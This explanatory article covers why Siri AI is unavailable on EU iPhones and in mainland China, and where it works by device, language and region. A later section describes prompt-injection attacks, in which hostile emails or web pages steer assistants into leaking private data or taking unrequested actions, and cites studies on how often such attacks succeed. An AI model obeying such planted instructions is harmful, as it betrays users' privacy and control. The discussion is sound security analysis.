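# Where Siri AI is available, and why the European Union and mainland China are left out

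## What Siri AI is and which EU law is in dispute

Siri AI is the rebuilt version of Siri, the voice assistant on Apple's phones, tablets, computers, watches and headsets. Apple announced it on 8 June 2026 and released it as a public beta on 14 September. It is part of Apple Intelligence, the company's wider set of AI features, which supports more languages and regions than Siri AI does. In the European Union, iPhones and iPads keep the older Siri, which Apple blames on the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law on large digital platforms. Apple does not offer Siri AI at all in mainland China, citing Chinese regulatory requirements.

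### What it does and where it runs

The older Siri deals mostly with short, self-contained commands such as setting a timer or calling a contact. Siri AI can also use information from the user's own content, such as messages, emails and photos, which Apple calls "personal context understanding". In its press release of 8 June, Apple (2026) gives the examples of finding a restaurant that a friend recommended in a message, a hotel confirmation number in an old email, and photos from a recent family trip. The feature also works with other companies' apps if their developers make the content available to Spotlight, the search system in Apple's software.

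Siri AI can also read the screen. Someone who receives a text about a potluck dinner can ask what to bring and then have the assistant add a recipe to the Notes app. The older Siri could already carry out some actions inside apps, but the new one can do more, including drafting an email from scratch or editing a set of photos and sharing it. It looks up current information on the web and lets users ask follow-up questions. A separate Siri app keeps past conversations and syncs them between a user's devices. When Siri AI drafts an email or a message, it can imitate the way the user normally writes to that recipient, such as using short bullet points in emails to a manager.

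An assistant of this kind needs much deeper access to a phone than an ordinary chatbot app has, because it must search private messages, see what other apps display and operate those apps. Apple and the EU are arguing about this access.

Siri AI uses Apple Foundation Models, Apple's own family of AI models, some of which run on the phone or computer and others on a server system called Private Cloud Compute. A system orchestrator connects the assistant to the Spotlight index, which it uses to find the user's content, and to the App Toolbox. Both are core capabilities that work entirely on the device. Apple says that it does not store personal data from requests sent to the servers, that nobody, including Apple, can see the data, and that outside experts can check this. Some recent devices also run a more powerful on-device model, which gives Siri more expressive voices and more accurate dictation.

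Siri AI's underlying models build on Google's technology. In a joint statement in January 2026, Apple and Google said that the next generation of Apple Foundation Models would build on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology. 9to5Mac, reporting on Apple's September product event, also said that Siri AI uses the Google partnership. Apple's June press release mentions only Apple's own models, which is consistent with the joint statement because the models carry Apple's name and run on Apple's devices and Private Cloud Compute.

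### The releases from June to December 2026

Apple gives matching updates to its operating systems the same number, so "27.3" refers to the updates to iOS (iPhone), iPadOS (iPad), macOS (Mac), watchOS (Apple Watch) and visionOS (Vision Pro headset).

| Date in 2026 | Release | Change to Siri AI |
|---|---|---|
| 8 June | Announcement | Developers can start testing it |
| 14 September | iOS 27 and its sister systems | Public beta, in English only |
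| 26 October | 27.2 updates | Five more languages |
| 3 November | First developer beta of 27.3 | Any developer can connect an app |

When Apple (2026) announced the September release, it promised the additional languages for October, and its list of news headlines dates their arrival to 26 October. Shaw (2026), in *Apple rolls out iOS 27.2 with Siri AI memory and five languages*, links them to the 27.2 update and reports that update as news on 29 October, but Apple's own date for the languages is more reliable.

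Apple had not released version 27.3 to the public as of 7 December. It gave developers the release candidate that day, a week after the third beta, according to MacRumors' *Apple Seeds iOS 27.3 and iPadOS 27.3 Release Candidates* (2026). A release candidate becomes the public version unless final testing finds more bugs. In *Apple verteilt iOS 27.3 und Co. als Release Candidate*, van Genabith (2026) expected the public release the following week.

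### How 27.3 opens Siri AI to other apps

Before November, apps from other companies could connect to Siri AI only if their developers fit the apps' content and actions into categories, or "domains", that Apple had defined. Many apps did not fit. Tsai (2026), in *Siri AI Open to "All" Developers*, quotes the developer Jordan Morgan on having to "squeeze our apps into boxes Apple picked".

The 27.3 beta removes that restriction. It includes a developer preview of the new tools, which let any app offer its content and custom actions to Siri AI. Developers describe those actions to the operating system with App Intents, an Apple framework. Apple's examples are checking a delivery, booking a reservation and placing an order. In many cases the user no longer has to name the app. If a ride-hailing app is showing a trip's progress on the screen, a request to change the address goes to that app.

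For longer tasks, developers can add "skills", text files with instructions for combining several actions. The writer Federico Viticci, whom Tsai also quotes, examined the beta's code and reported that Siri AI starts with only the names and short descriptions of the available skills. When a skill suits the request, Siri AI loads its full instructions and follows them for the current turn of the conversation. The skill can then return a result or a further question for the user. Apple put three of its own skills in the first beta, one of which covers selecting and editing text in Notes.

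Users will not see most of this at once. Levytam (2026) reported in *Apple Opens Siri AI App Integrations to All Developers* that developers could begin internal testing in November, but the App Store will not accept apps with the new features until spring. The preview also comes with restrictions in the EU, daily limits on use and future charges for people who want more, according to Radar Digital's *Apple releases Siri AI for third-party apps on iOS 27.3* (2026). Van Genabith reports that some testers reached their daily limit after a few fairly simple requests.

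Opening Siri AI to any app made the regional gaps easier to notice, because iPhone owners in the EU now go without whatever other companies build on it, as well as Siri AI itself. The difference can grow with every app that connects. A company in the EU can prepare its iPhone app for Siri AI, but its customers at home cannot use the result on their iPhones. Rui Carmo, a blogger who had no hope of using Siri AI on an iPhone in the EU, called Apple's announcement "vaguely insulting and highly disingenuous". His was the only complaint about Europe among the reactions that Tsai collected, and most of the other developers were delighted.

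In early December the loss from missing third-party apps was still small, because nobody anywhere could yet download an app with the new custom actions from the App Store. Apple's own additions will arrive sooner. Van Genabith notes that iOS 27.3 gives Siri AI new tasks in Mail, Calendar, Contacts and other apps, but only outside the EU.

### The Digital Markets Act

The DMA is an EU regulation that has applied since May 2023. It places duties of openness and fair treatment on "gatekeepers", companies that control a large digital platform through which many businesses reach their customers. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, designates the gatekeepers, enforces the law and can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. The law presumes that a company qualifies if it has a market value of at least €75 billion or annual European turnover of at least €7.5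 billion, and runs a platform with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users a year in the EU. A designation covers particular platforms, not everything a company sells. The Commission designated Apple for iOS, the App Store and the Safari browser in September 2023, and added iPadOS in April 2024. Those decisions did not cover the Mac or the Vision Pro, and Apple offers Siri AI on both in the EU.

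One of a gatekeeper's duties concerns interoperability, the ability of other companies' products to use the same device features as the gatekeeper's own. For example, another brand's headphones would connect to an iPhone as easily as Apple's AirPods do. For Siri AI, the products are rival assistants, such as those of OpenAI or Google, and the features are the ones that let an assistant find personal content, read the screen and act in apps. In its June statement, *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU*, Apple says that over several months EU regulators accepted none of its proposals for launching Siri AI while "safely supporting other virtual assistants". Stan (2026), in *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*, reported on the day of the announcement that Apple gave no date for a European launch on the iPhone or iPad. The Commission reads the law differently, and the exact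 wording of the interoperability duty is important to that disagreement.

### Gaps by region, language and device

People may lack Siri AI for reasons other than the DMA. They may be in a region where it is unavailable, use an unsupported language or own a device that cannot run it, and each of these has a different cause and remedy.

Of the gaps in Siri AI's availability, only the regional one involves governments. In the EU, availability depends on the operating system, so the same person can have Siri AI on a Mac and the older Siri on an iPhone. The phone's age and price make no difference, and even the newest iPhone 18 Pro has the older Siri. In mainland China, Siri AI is unavailable on every type of device.

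The languages Siri AI supports depend on Apple's progress in developing it, not on European regulators. Siri AI began in English and gained five languages in October, but German is not among them, although other Apple Intelligence features support it. A Mac owner in Munich can therefore use Siri AI by switching the computer to English. Even in New York, a German speaker cannot use it in German on any device.

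Some devices lack the assistant because of their hardware. Siri AI needs a fairly recent model, and the cut-off can fall within a single product generation. Apple supports the iPhone 15 Pro, for example, but not the ordinary iPhone 15. The owner of an unsupported phone would have to buy a newer one even if the law or language support changed.

The gaps can also overlap. An iPhone owner in Berlin who speaks only German faces two of them, even with a new enough phone. If Apple and the Commission settled their dispute and Apple released the current version of Siri AI across the EU, the phone could run it in English, French or Spanish, but still not in German.

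## Where Siri AI works, by device, country and language

The table shows which devices people in each region could use Siri AI on in early December 2026. It applies to people who have a recent enough device, use a supported language and have an Apple account registered in the region where they live.

| Device | European Union | Mainland China | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone | No | No | Yes |
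| iPad | No | No | Yes |
| Apple Watch | No | No | Yes, if paired with an iPhone that has Siri AI |
| Mac | Yes | No | Yes |
| Vision Pro | Yes | No | Yes |

Apple's exclusion covers the EU's 27 member states, so it does not affect the United Kingdom, Switzerland or Norway. Norway does miss out on another iOS 27 feature, Tap to Share, which lets shops exchange receipts and customer details with a tap during a payment. Apple withholds that feature from the whole European Economic Area (EEA), which consists of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, according to MacRumors' *iOS 27 Features You Can't Use in the EU*.

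The hardware requirements are the same everywhere. Siri AI runs on the iPhone 15 Pro and 15 Pro Max, all iPhone 16 and later models, and any iPad or Mac with an M1 or later chip. It also runs on the MacBook Neo and the two most recent versions of the iPad mini. On Apple Watch, it requires a Series 9, Ultra 2, SE 3 or later. Apple says on its support page that the AI models can take up to 14 GB of storage on the newest devices and up to 8 GB on most others.

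### What people in the EU go without

Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) gives the fullest list of the missing features. EU iPhones and iPads lack the Siri app, the new writing tools and the expanded version of Visual Intelligence, which answers questions about images and on-screen content. They also lack every other Siri AI feature that Apple announced in June. On the iPhone, these include a Siri mode in the Camera app that lets people photograph a plate of food and ask about its nutritional content.

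Most of the rest of Apple Intelligence works on these devices. People in the EU can use the new photo-editing tools, the image generator Image Playground and the new features in Safari. Anyone without Siri AI's version of Writing Tools can still use the older one. An iPhone owner in Madrid can have the phone extend the edges of a photograph, for example, but cannot ask it to find a hotel confirmation in an old email.

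Chatbot apps can replace some of Siri AI's features. *Why Siri AI Isn't Available in the EU (and What Works)*, a June guide from a company that sells AI courses, recommends assigning ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude to the iPhone's Action Button, which opens the app with one press. These apps can hold a conversation and answer questions about photos, but the guide notes that they cannot see what is on the screen or act in other apps.

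In the EU, Siri AI works on the Mac but not on the iPhone, because the Commission's DMA designations do not cover the Mac. Someone who owns both cannot start a conversation in the Siri app on the Mac and continue it on the phone.

The Apple Watch doesn't have Siri AI in the EU because it needs a paired iPhone that also has Siri AI, and no iPhone in the EU qualifies. Some early reports got this wrong. In June, IT Brief Australia listed the watch with the Mac and Vision Pro as devices on which people in the EU would have the assistant. Apple's announcement that day had already listed the watch with the iPhone and iPad as devices that would not have it there, and the company repeated this in October.

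The Vision Pro exception may not have worked properly at first. In a post on Apple's developer forum, *No Siri AI in visionOS 27 with a non-US Apple ID*, a user complained that the assistant did not appear on the headset unless the owner had a US account, even with the language set to English, and that many French owners with French accounts had the same problem. The post concerns a test version from before the September release, and Apple has always said that the headset has Siri AI in the EU, so a bug or an unfinished rollout is a more likely explanation than a hidden exclusion.

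Apple does not sell HomeView, its new hub for controlling a smart home, in the EU. The hub went on sale in eight countries on 13 November, at a US price of $299. MacRumors reported in October that Apple would not offer it in the EU because Siri AI is unavailable on iOS there. Apple does still sell its watches in the EU, with the older Siri.

Siri AI may come to smart speakers next. The third beta of 27.3 lets the HomePod mini 2 run it if the speaker and the owner's iPhone both have the new software, according to Gizchina's *iOS 27.3 Is Almost Here, and iPhone Duo Owners Win Big* (2026). If the speaker depends on the iPhone in the same way the watch does, EU households will not get Siri AI on the speaker either.

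### Languages

In an announcement on 26 October, Apple added five languages to the original English and promised four more by the end of the year (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *Siri AI Adds Languages*).

| Languages | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| English | Public since 14 September |
| French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, Spanish | Public since 26 October |
| Traditional Chinese, Norwegian, Turkish, Vietnamese | Promised by the end of 2026; apparently in testing since 3 November |
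| Danish, Dutch, German, Italian, Swedish, Simplified Chinese | Other Apple Intelligence features only |

The four promised languages had not reached the public by 7 December, but they were probably in the 27.3 betas from the start. DoNews' *iOS 27.3 Beta上线* (2026), a brief item on a Chinese news site, reported four new languages in the first beta, including Traditional Chinese, for a total of ten. An AI model wrote the item, so it is weak evidence by itself. iTouch.hu's *Új nyelvekkel bővült a Siri AI az iOS 27.3-ban* (2026), on a Hungarian site, gave the same numbers at about the same time, citing 9to5Mac, but listed the new languages as German, Italian, Dutch and Russian, without Traditional Chinese.

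Those names are almost certainly wrong, because Apple Intelligence does not support Russian and Apple had promised a different set of four only eight days before. Apple's four also bring the six existing languages to the expected total of ten. Radar Digital still listed only the six older languages as requirements for the developer preview on 4 November, so there is some doubt about how fully the new ones worked in that first beta.

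Gizchina expected 27.3 to arrive between 11 and 14 December, because Apple released the equivalent updates on 11 or 12 December in each of the three previous years. If the finished update arrives then and includes the languages, Apple will keep its promise with a couple of weeks to spare.

Apple has added languages in an order that favours people who can use Siri AI on a phone. Once the four languages arrive, Siri AI will still lack six that Apple Intelligence supports: Danish, Dutch, German, Italian and Swedish, which are spoken mainly in the EU, and Simplified Chinese, the standard script of mainland China. French, Spanish and Portuguese are also EU languages, but most of their speakers live elsewhere. Apple may simply have started with the languages that would bring in the most new users.

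Language support can also vary by device. Apple's list of Apple Intelligence languages for the Vision Pro is shorter than the one for its phones and computers, and lacks Portuguese. Someone in Lisbon should therefore be able to use Siri AI in Portuguese on a Mac, but perhaps not on a Vision Pro.

### What changed in November

French and the other four languages arrived about two weeks before the mid-November date that some accounts give. The mistake may come from Tsai's widely read blog, which covered the expansion only on 11 November, in a post quoting the 26 October announcement. Apple published no further notice about Siri AI's languages in the weeks after that announcement. On 21 November, Apple's list of news headlines had only one entry for that month, the launch of HomeView.

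On 18 November, more than three weeks after the expansion, Apple's product page for Ireland still listed Siri AI as available only in English.

November's significant changes reached only people testing 27.3. *What's New in iOS 27.3 Beta 2* (Levytam, 2026) reports that, besides the new languages, the second beta let Siri use Health data and take a full web page into account in Safari.

None of this changed Siri AI's availability in the EU. On 4 November, the day after the first beta, the French technology site Clubic covered Apple's decision to open Siri AI to all developers. In *Siri AI va pouvoir agir dans toutes vos applications*, Golberg (2026) noted that the assistant remained unavailable in Europe. According to the headline, Apple is still leaving France aside.

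That is true of the iPhone, the iPad and the watch. But by then Mac owners in France had been able to use Siri AI in French for nine days, and "Europe" is too broad because the exclusion applies only in the EU. Naït Mazi (2026) was more precise in *iOS 27.2 apporte Siri AI en français, mais*, written in September when French first appeared in a test version. He warned readers that support for French did not mean availability in France, and that the Swiss, Canadians and other French speakers outside the EU would benefit. His warning also needs an exception for the Mac.

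### What counts as being in the EU

Apple's support page for Apple Intelligence describes the features available to "users based in the EU", but it does not explain how Apple decides who is based there for Siri AI. Apple could use the iPhone's location, the country of the owner's Apple account or a combination. The choice matters to travellers, people who have recently moved and anyone with accounts in two countries.

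Apple has been clearer in the past. When it first kept Apple Intelligence off EU iPhones, in 2024 and early 2025, the block applied only if the phone was in the EU and the account was registered there. An earlier Apple support page, *How to get Apple Intelligence*, set out this rule and said the features would work for EU residents while they travelled outside the EU. MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Rolling Out in the European Union Starting in April 2025* (2024) reported that people in the EU with a US App Store account could use the features if they set the phone's language and region to the United States.

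Apple has applied a stricter rule to the Maps feature that records the places a person has visited. The feature is not available in the EU, and access depends on the account's region, according to the Apple news site Apfelpatient. If someone with an EU account takes an iPhone to Switzerland or the United States, Maps does not record visits there either.

For Siri AI itself, the evidence is thin and contradictory. The June guide *Why Siri AI Isn't Available in the EU (and What Works)* describes a system that relies mostly on a phone's physical location and very little on the account's region. Since iOS 17.4, two background services on the iPhone have determined its location from several signals, including its SIM card and nearby Wi-Fi networks. A virtual private network (VPN), which makes an internet connection appear to come from another country, changes none of those signals. The guide adds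 that, according to early testers, only a non-EU account on a phone physically outside the EU worked reliably.

Some iPhone owners in Germany and Belgium have reported the opposite. They said they got Siri AI at home by signing in to the App Store with a US account and setting both the phone and Siri to US English, while keeping their German or Belgian account for everything else. One had left the phone's region set to Belgium. These reports fit the rule from 2024, and the complaints from French Vision Pro owners also suggest that the account's country matters. But a handful of reports is not enough to establish what Apple's software checks, and Apple could block this workaround at any time.

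The sources differ most over travellers. An American visiting Paris with an American account would keep Siri AI under either the 2024 rule or the Maps rule, which fits Apple's general statement that Apple Intelligence continues to work when people travel to other regions. Only the June guide's version would cast doubt on this. A Parisian visiting New York with a French account would get Siri AI for the trip under the 2024 rule but not under the Maps rule. Visitors to the EU can reasonably expect to keep Siri AI, but EU residents may not get it abroad.

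Apple's published rule for mainland China covers all of Apple Intelligence, including Siri AI. A phone bought in mainland China cannot run the features anywhere in the world. A phone bought elsewhere can run them unless it is in mainland China and its owner's account is also registered there. A visitor from Canada whose phone was bought and account registered in Canada can therefore use Siri AI in Shanghai.

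The 27.3 updates will relax the Chinese rule for other features. Gizchina reported that they would bring Apple Intelligence to iPhones in China, but without Siri AI.

### Developers in the EU

App developers located in the EU also cannot test or use the new Siri AI features for their apps on the iPhone, iPad or Apple Watch, even if they intend to sell only in countries where the assistant is available. Apple stated this in June, and the restriction became a bigger disadvantage in November, when the company let every developer connect an app. Apple did not include the Mac in the restriction, so a developer in Prague should be able to test the Mac version of an app but not the iPhone version.

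In *Supported end-to-end testing route for EU-based developers targeting Siri AI*, Noel133708 asked Apple for a way for developers in the EU to test their apps fully with Siri AI while respecting the rules. The developer explained that Apple's testing tools and simulator could check parts of an app's connection to Siri AI but did not appear to replace a full test on a real iPhone. Developers need to check, for example, whether the assistant finds the right action for a spoken request, asks a sensible question when a detail is missing and recovers from an error. Noel133708 suggested that Apple could provide remote access to devices outside the EU or a controlled testing mode.

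An Apple engineer replied with a link to a form for requesting interoperability with iOS and iPadOS in the EU, but did not offer a way to test. Companies use that form to ask for access to features of Apple's systems, which is part of the wider dispute over the DMA. A small company in the EU therefore has to release an iPhone feature it has never seen working, rely on colleagues or contractors abroad, or wait, while its competitors in London and Zurich can test locally.

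### Age and usage limits

Two restrictions apply in every region. Children under 13 may not use Siri AI, according to Radar Digital, and everyone else has a daily limit on features that rely on Apple's servers. The limit also covers tools such as Image Playground and the new photo editing. Apple says the limit can vary with the feature, the complexity of the request and the demand on its systems.

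At the September event, Apple said that most plans of iCloud+, its paid storage subscription, would include increased access, according to 9to5Mac. By early November, Apple had not announced prices for the increased access or when charges would begin. In mid-November, Levytam reported that the second beta of 27.3 added daily caps tied to iCloud+ plans.

### Four cases

A French speaker with an iPhone in Paris cannot use Siri AI. Until 26 October, neither the language nor the region was supported. The 27.2 update added French, but the region is still not eligible. Setting the phone to English or buying a newer model makes no difference. The phone keeps the older Siri and the other Apple Intelligence features in French. An account registered outside the EU might allow access, but Apple does not promise that it will.

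The same person can use Siri AI in French on a Mac in Paris if the Mac has an M1 or later chip and the 27.2 update. Between 14 September and 26 October it would have worked only in English. Apple requires the Mac's language and Siri's language to match, so both must be set to French. Siri AI can then search the messages, emails and photos on the Mac, including those synced from the iPhone through Apple's syncing service.

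A French speaker in Montreal has been able to use Siri AI in French since 26 October on an iPhone 15 Pro or a later supported model. An Apple Watch paired with that phone can run it too. Siri AI should keep working if the owner travels to Paris, because their account is Canadian, although a Parisian could not use it on the same phone.

*A German speaker in Zurich*, unlike the Parisian, is held back by language rather than location. Switzerland is outside the EU, so Siri AI is available there on every supported device, but not in German. Nicolas (2026) confirmed in *Siri AI* that German was still missing after the October update. The Zurich resident can use the assistant in English or French, but only by switching the whole phone, including its menus, to that language. An agreement between Apple and the Commission would not help this person, who only needs Apple to add German.

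## Apple's case: immediate access for rival assistants would be unsafe

Apple says it is willing to let rival assistants do what Siri AI does on EU iPhones, but not from the day Siri AI launches there. It wants 18 months to phase in a safeguard, during which people in the EU could already use Siri AI. Apple made the security case for this plan in its statement of 8 June, and had made a longer version of it in May in comments to the Commission about Google's Android.

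### The argument

Apple's case starts with Siri AI's access to private content and other apps. Nicolas Lellouche, who interviewed Apple's marketing chief, Greg Joswiak, for the French site Numerama, describes a "semantic index" of all the owner's communications and data. Pixel Envy's *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads* quotes the passage in translation.

Apple says that, under the Commission's interpretation, the DMA would require it to give any virtual assistant direct access to private data and direct control of other apps as soon as Siri AI became available in the EU. The assistant could read and send messages, make purchases, open files and take actions in any app, while the user could not continuously see or control what it was doing.

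Attackers can hijack such assistants. Apple cites security researchers who have shown that AI systems can steal passwords and photos, or permanently alter files and account settings, without the owner's consent. In prompt injection, a common method, an attacker puts instructions in something the assistant will read, such as an email or a web page, and the assistant follows them as if they came from its user.

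If Apple's argument is right, a launch on the Commission's terms would open EU iPhones to many assistants before anyone had built protections against hijacking. Joswiak told reporters that the Commission was asking for "a very risky experiment" on tens of millions of people (Reuters, quoted in Tsai, *No Siri AI in EU*, 2026).

The argument applies even if rival companies are honest, because a careful developer's assistant can still obey an instruction in a stranger's email, and nobody can retrieve the data it leaks. Siri AI may be vulnerable too, but each additional assistant with full access gives attackers another target, and some of those assistants may come from small firms with few security staff.

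According to Lellouche, Apple also suggests that advertisers would use AI to collect people's data if Europe forced Apple to open the system. Checks on the companies behind the assistants could reduce that danger, but they would do much less to stop an outsider from hijacking an honest company's assistant.

### What the Commission would require

Apple's statement paraphrases the regulators rather than quoting them, and their own account differs on user consent. The Commission says that rival assistants should get the same underlying iPhone capabilities as Siri "with appropriate user consent", according to MacRumors' *Tim Cook Holds 'Constructive' Talks With EU Over Siri AI Launch* (2026). Joswiak told Numerama that a third party could read messages, delete photos and act in apps "without you knowing or consenting".

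The Commission has described its demands in more detail for Android, in draft measures issued on 27 April 2026 on how Google should open that system to other companies' assistants. Apple (2026) responded on 13 May. It acknowledged that the measures have no legal effect on its products, but said that applying them to the iPhone would be incompatible with how it designs those products.

According to Apple, the draft would let any Android app continuously access the microphone, camera and screen contents, obtain data from other apps, and act in those apps. Once called, an assistant could keep recording until the user ended the conversation. Google would also have to support overlays, which let one app draw on top of another and which criminals use to imitate genuine screens. Apple added that the draft appeared to give Google no way to exclude a company it knew was breaking the law.

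Google objected to the final version on similar grounds. In *The DMA should not undercut security & privacy for Europeans*, it argues that assistants already use Android's capabilities safely, partly because phone makers vet them. It says the Commission's decision grants powerful permissions without those safeguards. Google has the same commercial interest as Apple in limiting access, so its agreement adds little independent support to Apple's case.

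The Android measures make Apple's description of the breadth of access plausible, but they do not support Joswiak's remark about consent. In May, Apple complained that the draft relied almost entirely on user consent, which is very different from requiring none. The disagreement is about whether a user's permission gives enough protection.

### The Trusted System Agent

Apple's proposed safeguard is the Trusted System Agent, software that would stand between the data on a device and another company's AI model. Rival assistants could use the same features as Siri AI, but only through the agent. Bloomberg Law's *Apple Delays Siri AI in EU, Says Regulators Won't Engage* (2026) describes it as an EU-only solution that would limit the data assistants could access.

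The fullest public description is one paragraph in Apple's May response, which does not use the later name. Apple proposes an "AI-native trusted OS agent" to which other assistants would send their requests. The agent would carry out authorised operations, keep them within the system's protections and check that they matched what the user had asked for. Rival assistants would get equivalent ways for users to open them and an equivalent place in the phone's interface. Their makers would then compete on the quality of their AI rather than on how much privileged access they could get.

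Suppose someone asks a rival assistant for directions to the place where a friend suggested going swimming. With direct access to the person's messages, the assistant could search them itself and might send many of them to its maker's servers. If it had to go through the agent, it would presumably pass on the request and receive only the name of the place.

Kyle Howells, the developer who gave this example, thinks it shows the weakness of the design. If Apple's software does the searching, the rival's model cannot do the part of the job it might do better. A person who chose another assistant for its intelligence would still depend on Apple's to understand the messages. Tsai likewise objects that the agent would lock in the limits of Apple's technology and Apple's role as gatekeeper. He compares it to BrowserEngineKit, the framework through which Apple lets other companies run their own browser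 engines on the iPhone. Apple does not use that framework for its own browser, so it has less reason to make it work well.

Attackers could also try to hijack an agent that uses AI to interpret requests and search messages, because it must read text from strangers. A single well-defended agent may still be safer than dozens of assistants with direct access, particularly if fixed rules limit what it can do. In its short description, Apple does not explain how much of the protection would come from such rules and how much from the AI's judgement.

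Nobody outside the negotiations can settle these questions, because Apple has not published the design. Michael Veale, a professor of technology law at University College London, and Jan Penfrat of the campaign network European Digital Rights both made this complaint to Hart (2026), in *Apple wants Europe to blink*. The Commission refused a request for its correspondence, meeting notes and internal assessments on the agent (AsktheEU, *DMA compliance assessment of Apple's "Siri AI" and the "Trusted System Agent"*).

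Apple and the European Commission disagree about how much detail Apple gave regulators. Apple first proposed the idea in November 2025, according to a Financial Times report of 1 July that Gruber (2026) quotes. A Commission official told the newspaper that contact had been limited and that Apple had offered no concrete proposal beyond the general concept. Gruber, a veteran writer on Apple, says that the company sent a team including engineers to Brussels last winter and that it described its proposal at a press briefing as quite detailed. He finds Apple more credible because it spoke on the record and the official was anonymous. That is a reasonable but weak basis for judgment, because neither side has released the proposal.

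The Financial Times also reported that Apple had not yet built the agent and wanted assurances from the EU before starting. Gruber explains that Apple could spend up to two years building a complex system for one market, only for the Commission not to accept it. In June, Joswiak told reporters, "We do not currently have a solution that we can engineer for." He also told Numerama that none of Apple's engineers were then working on ways to open Siri AI to competitors.

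### The plan to launch first

Apple proposed to launch Siri AI in the EU and then introduce the agent gradually over 18 months. Newsday reported that the Commission rejected the proposal, which it considered a request for an exemption from the law. Some of the agent's functions might have reached rival assistants well before the 18 months ended, but Apple did not say in its statement which would come first or when.

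It does not give a starting date either. If the 18 months had begun with the public release on 14 September 2026, they would have ended in March 2028. If Apple had started building the agent when it first proposed the idea, in November 2025, the 18 months would have ended in May 2027, and Siri AI's lead over its rivals would have lasted about eight months.

### How often attacks succeed

Research supports Apple's claim that attackers can hijack assistants. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) demonstrated 14 attacks on Google's Gemini assistants, including the one on phones, using everyday material such as emails, calendar invitations and shared documents. Some extracted private data, streamed video of the user without approval or operated devices in the home. The researchers rated the severity of 73 per cent of the threats they analysed as high or critical. After they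 reported the problems, Google added defences, and the researchers lowered their ratings to between very low and medium.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes a public competition in which people attacked 22 AI agents in 44 realistic scenarios. Of 1.8 million attempts, over 60,000 made an agent break its rules, for example by revealing data or carrying out a forbidden transaction. That is only about 3 per cent, but attackers can try again, and in further tests nearly all the agents broke most of the rules in question within 10 to 100 attempts.

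*Piloting Claude for Chrome*, published by the AI company Anthropic in 2025, describes tests of an assistant that operates a web browser. Across 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios, attacks succeeded 23.6 per cent of the time without special defences and 11.2 per cent with them. Three months later, Anthropic reported a rate of about 1 per cent for a newer model with better defences, though on a different test, and warned that even this left a meaningful risk. An assistant that reads thousands of messages for millions of people gives attackers many chances to succeed.

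None of these studies tested Siri AI, and the attack success rates they report depend heavily on the model, the defences and the attacker's persistence. Apple says the risks are growing quickly. A hijacked assistant can do more damage as its abilities expand, but the studies also show that developers have made individual attacks less likely to work.

The day after Apple announced Siri AI, the cryptographer Matthew Green wrote in *Apple's Siri AI or more shouting into the void about private agents* (Cryptography Engineering, 2026) that even leading models still commonly fell for simple attacks. He noted that OpenAI had just introduced a "lockdown mode" that stops ChatGPT from searching the web, because a search might leak a user's sensitive documents.

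### Siri AI is exposed to the same attacks

Green, who was not writing in Apple's defence, considers Siri AI an especially bad case of what the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to text from untrusted sources and a way to send information out. An attacker who can supply the text may be able to make the assistant send out the private data.

Green's example is a business dinner for six. To arrange it, an assistant has to read the user's messages to find out who is free and who has an allergy, then look for a restaurant and send invitations. The same messages may reveal that one of the guests is having an affair. Private Cloud Compute can stop Apple and Google from reading any of this on their servers, but it can't stop the assistant from following instructions in a hostile email to put a private detail in a message.

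A reader who had not kept any sources replied below the post that Siri AI cannot reach the public internet directly and answers general questions from an index of web content that Apple maintains. If that is correct, Apple has closed one route by which data could leak, but Siri AI can still draft and send messages, which is another.

Apple has answered part of this objection. In its May response, it argued that the maker of an operating system has both the incentive and the means to protect users. The maker can restrict what content reaches each app, run screen capture in processes that no app can access, and exclude sensitive screens. These are good reasons to think that Apple could defend its own assistant better than an outside developer could, but they do not show how well Siri AI resists prompt injection. Apple gave no test results in its June statement and discussed hijacking only as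 a reason to keep other assistants out.

This gap matters because the plan is to launch Siri AI as safe enough while keeping its rivals out as too dangerous, and that comparison needs evidence about both. Veale told Hart that Apple had made an exception to its long-standing privacy and security model to stay relevant in AI. Hart concludes that Apple accepts for itself the kind of access it calls too dangerous for competitors.

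### Permission prompts

Howells would let users decide. He wants access to his own data even if Apple makes him go through a large privacy warning, a settings screen and a restart first. Apple could also ask permission for each app separately, so that an assistant might read someone's calendar but not their messages.

Some critics of the DMA also favour user choice. *The DMA Compliance Trap* (2026), a briefing from the think-tank network EPICENTER, proposes tiers of access. AI services could request deep access, and users could make an informed choice to grant or refuse it and change their minds later.

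Apple has answered this reply in the context of Android, arguing that people cannot meaningfully understand and manage permissions that last indefinitely, cover the whole system and interact with those of other apps. It adds that EU data protection law introduced several legal grounds for using personal data precisely to avoid relying too much on consent. That history is doubtful, since the EU's 1995 data protection directive already listed several grounds, but the practical point is sound because many people approve requests without reading them.

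Prompt injection makes the problem worse. A user may sensibly allow an assistant to read email, but that permission does nothing to stop a hostile email that arrives a month later. Asking again before each payment, deletion or outgoing message would help more, because the user could notice an action they had not requested. It would also make the assistant slower to use, and people who see the question twenty times a day may stop reading it. Apple's objection is strong against a single prompt at installation, but weaker against narrow permissions combined with confirmation of risky actions.

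### Vetting

Apple already reviews iPhone apps, and it could admit only assistants that met a published security standard. One of Tsai's readers suggested that the Commission would accept this if Apple held Siri AI to the same standard. According to MLex, a Commission official called the security objection a "non-argument" because the DMA lets companies take the steps necessary to protect their systems and users. She also mentioned reputable recipients and contractual safeguards, but those remarks seem to be about Google's search data, not control of a phone.

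Apple argues that the Commission allows such steps in theory but rules them out in practice. In its May response, Apple says that the Android draft interprets the law's protection for a system's "integrity" so narrowly that the protection becomes almost meaningless, and that the draft prevents effective vetting. If that is accurate, Apple has reason to doubt that it could reject an unsafe assistant. It has not publicly explained why vetting would be inadequate on the iPhone if the Commission did allow it.

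Reviewers vetting an assistant can check where it sends data and whether it asks before making a payment, but they cannot guarantee that its model will resist every future attack. Apple cannot guarantee that for Siri AI either.

### Macs and existing iPhone apps

Mac users in the EU can run Siri AI, and they can also run other companies' assistants at their own risk. Nick Heer, who writes Pixel Envy, says Apple's concern about third-party access "rings a little hollow" when the company is launching Siri AI on a relatively unrestricted system that may already have dozens of such apps.

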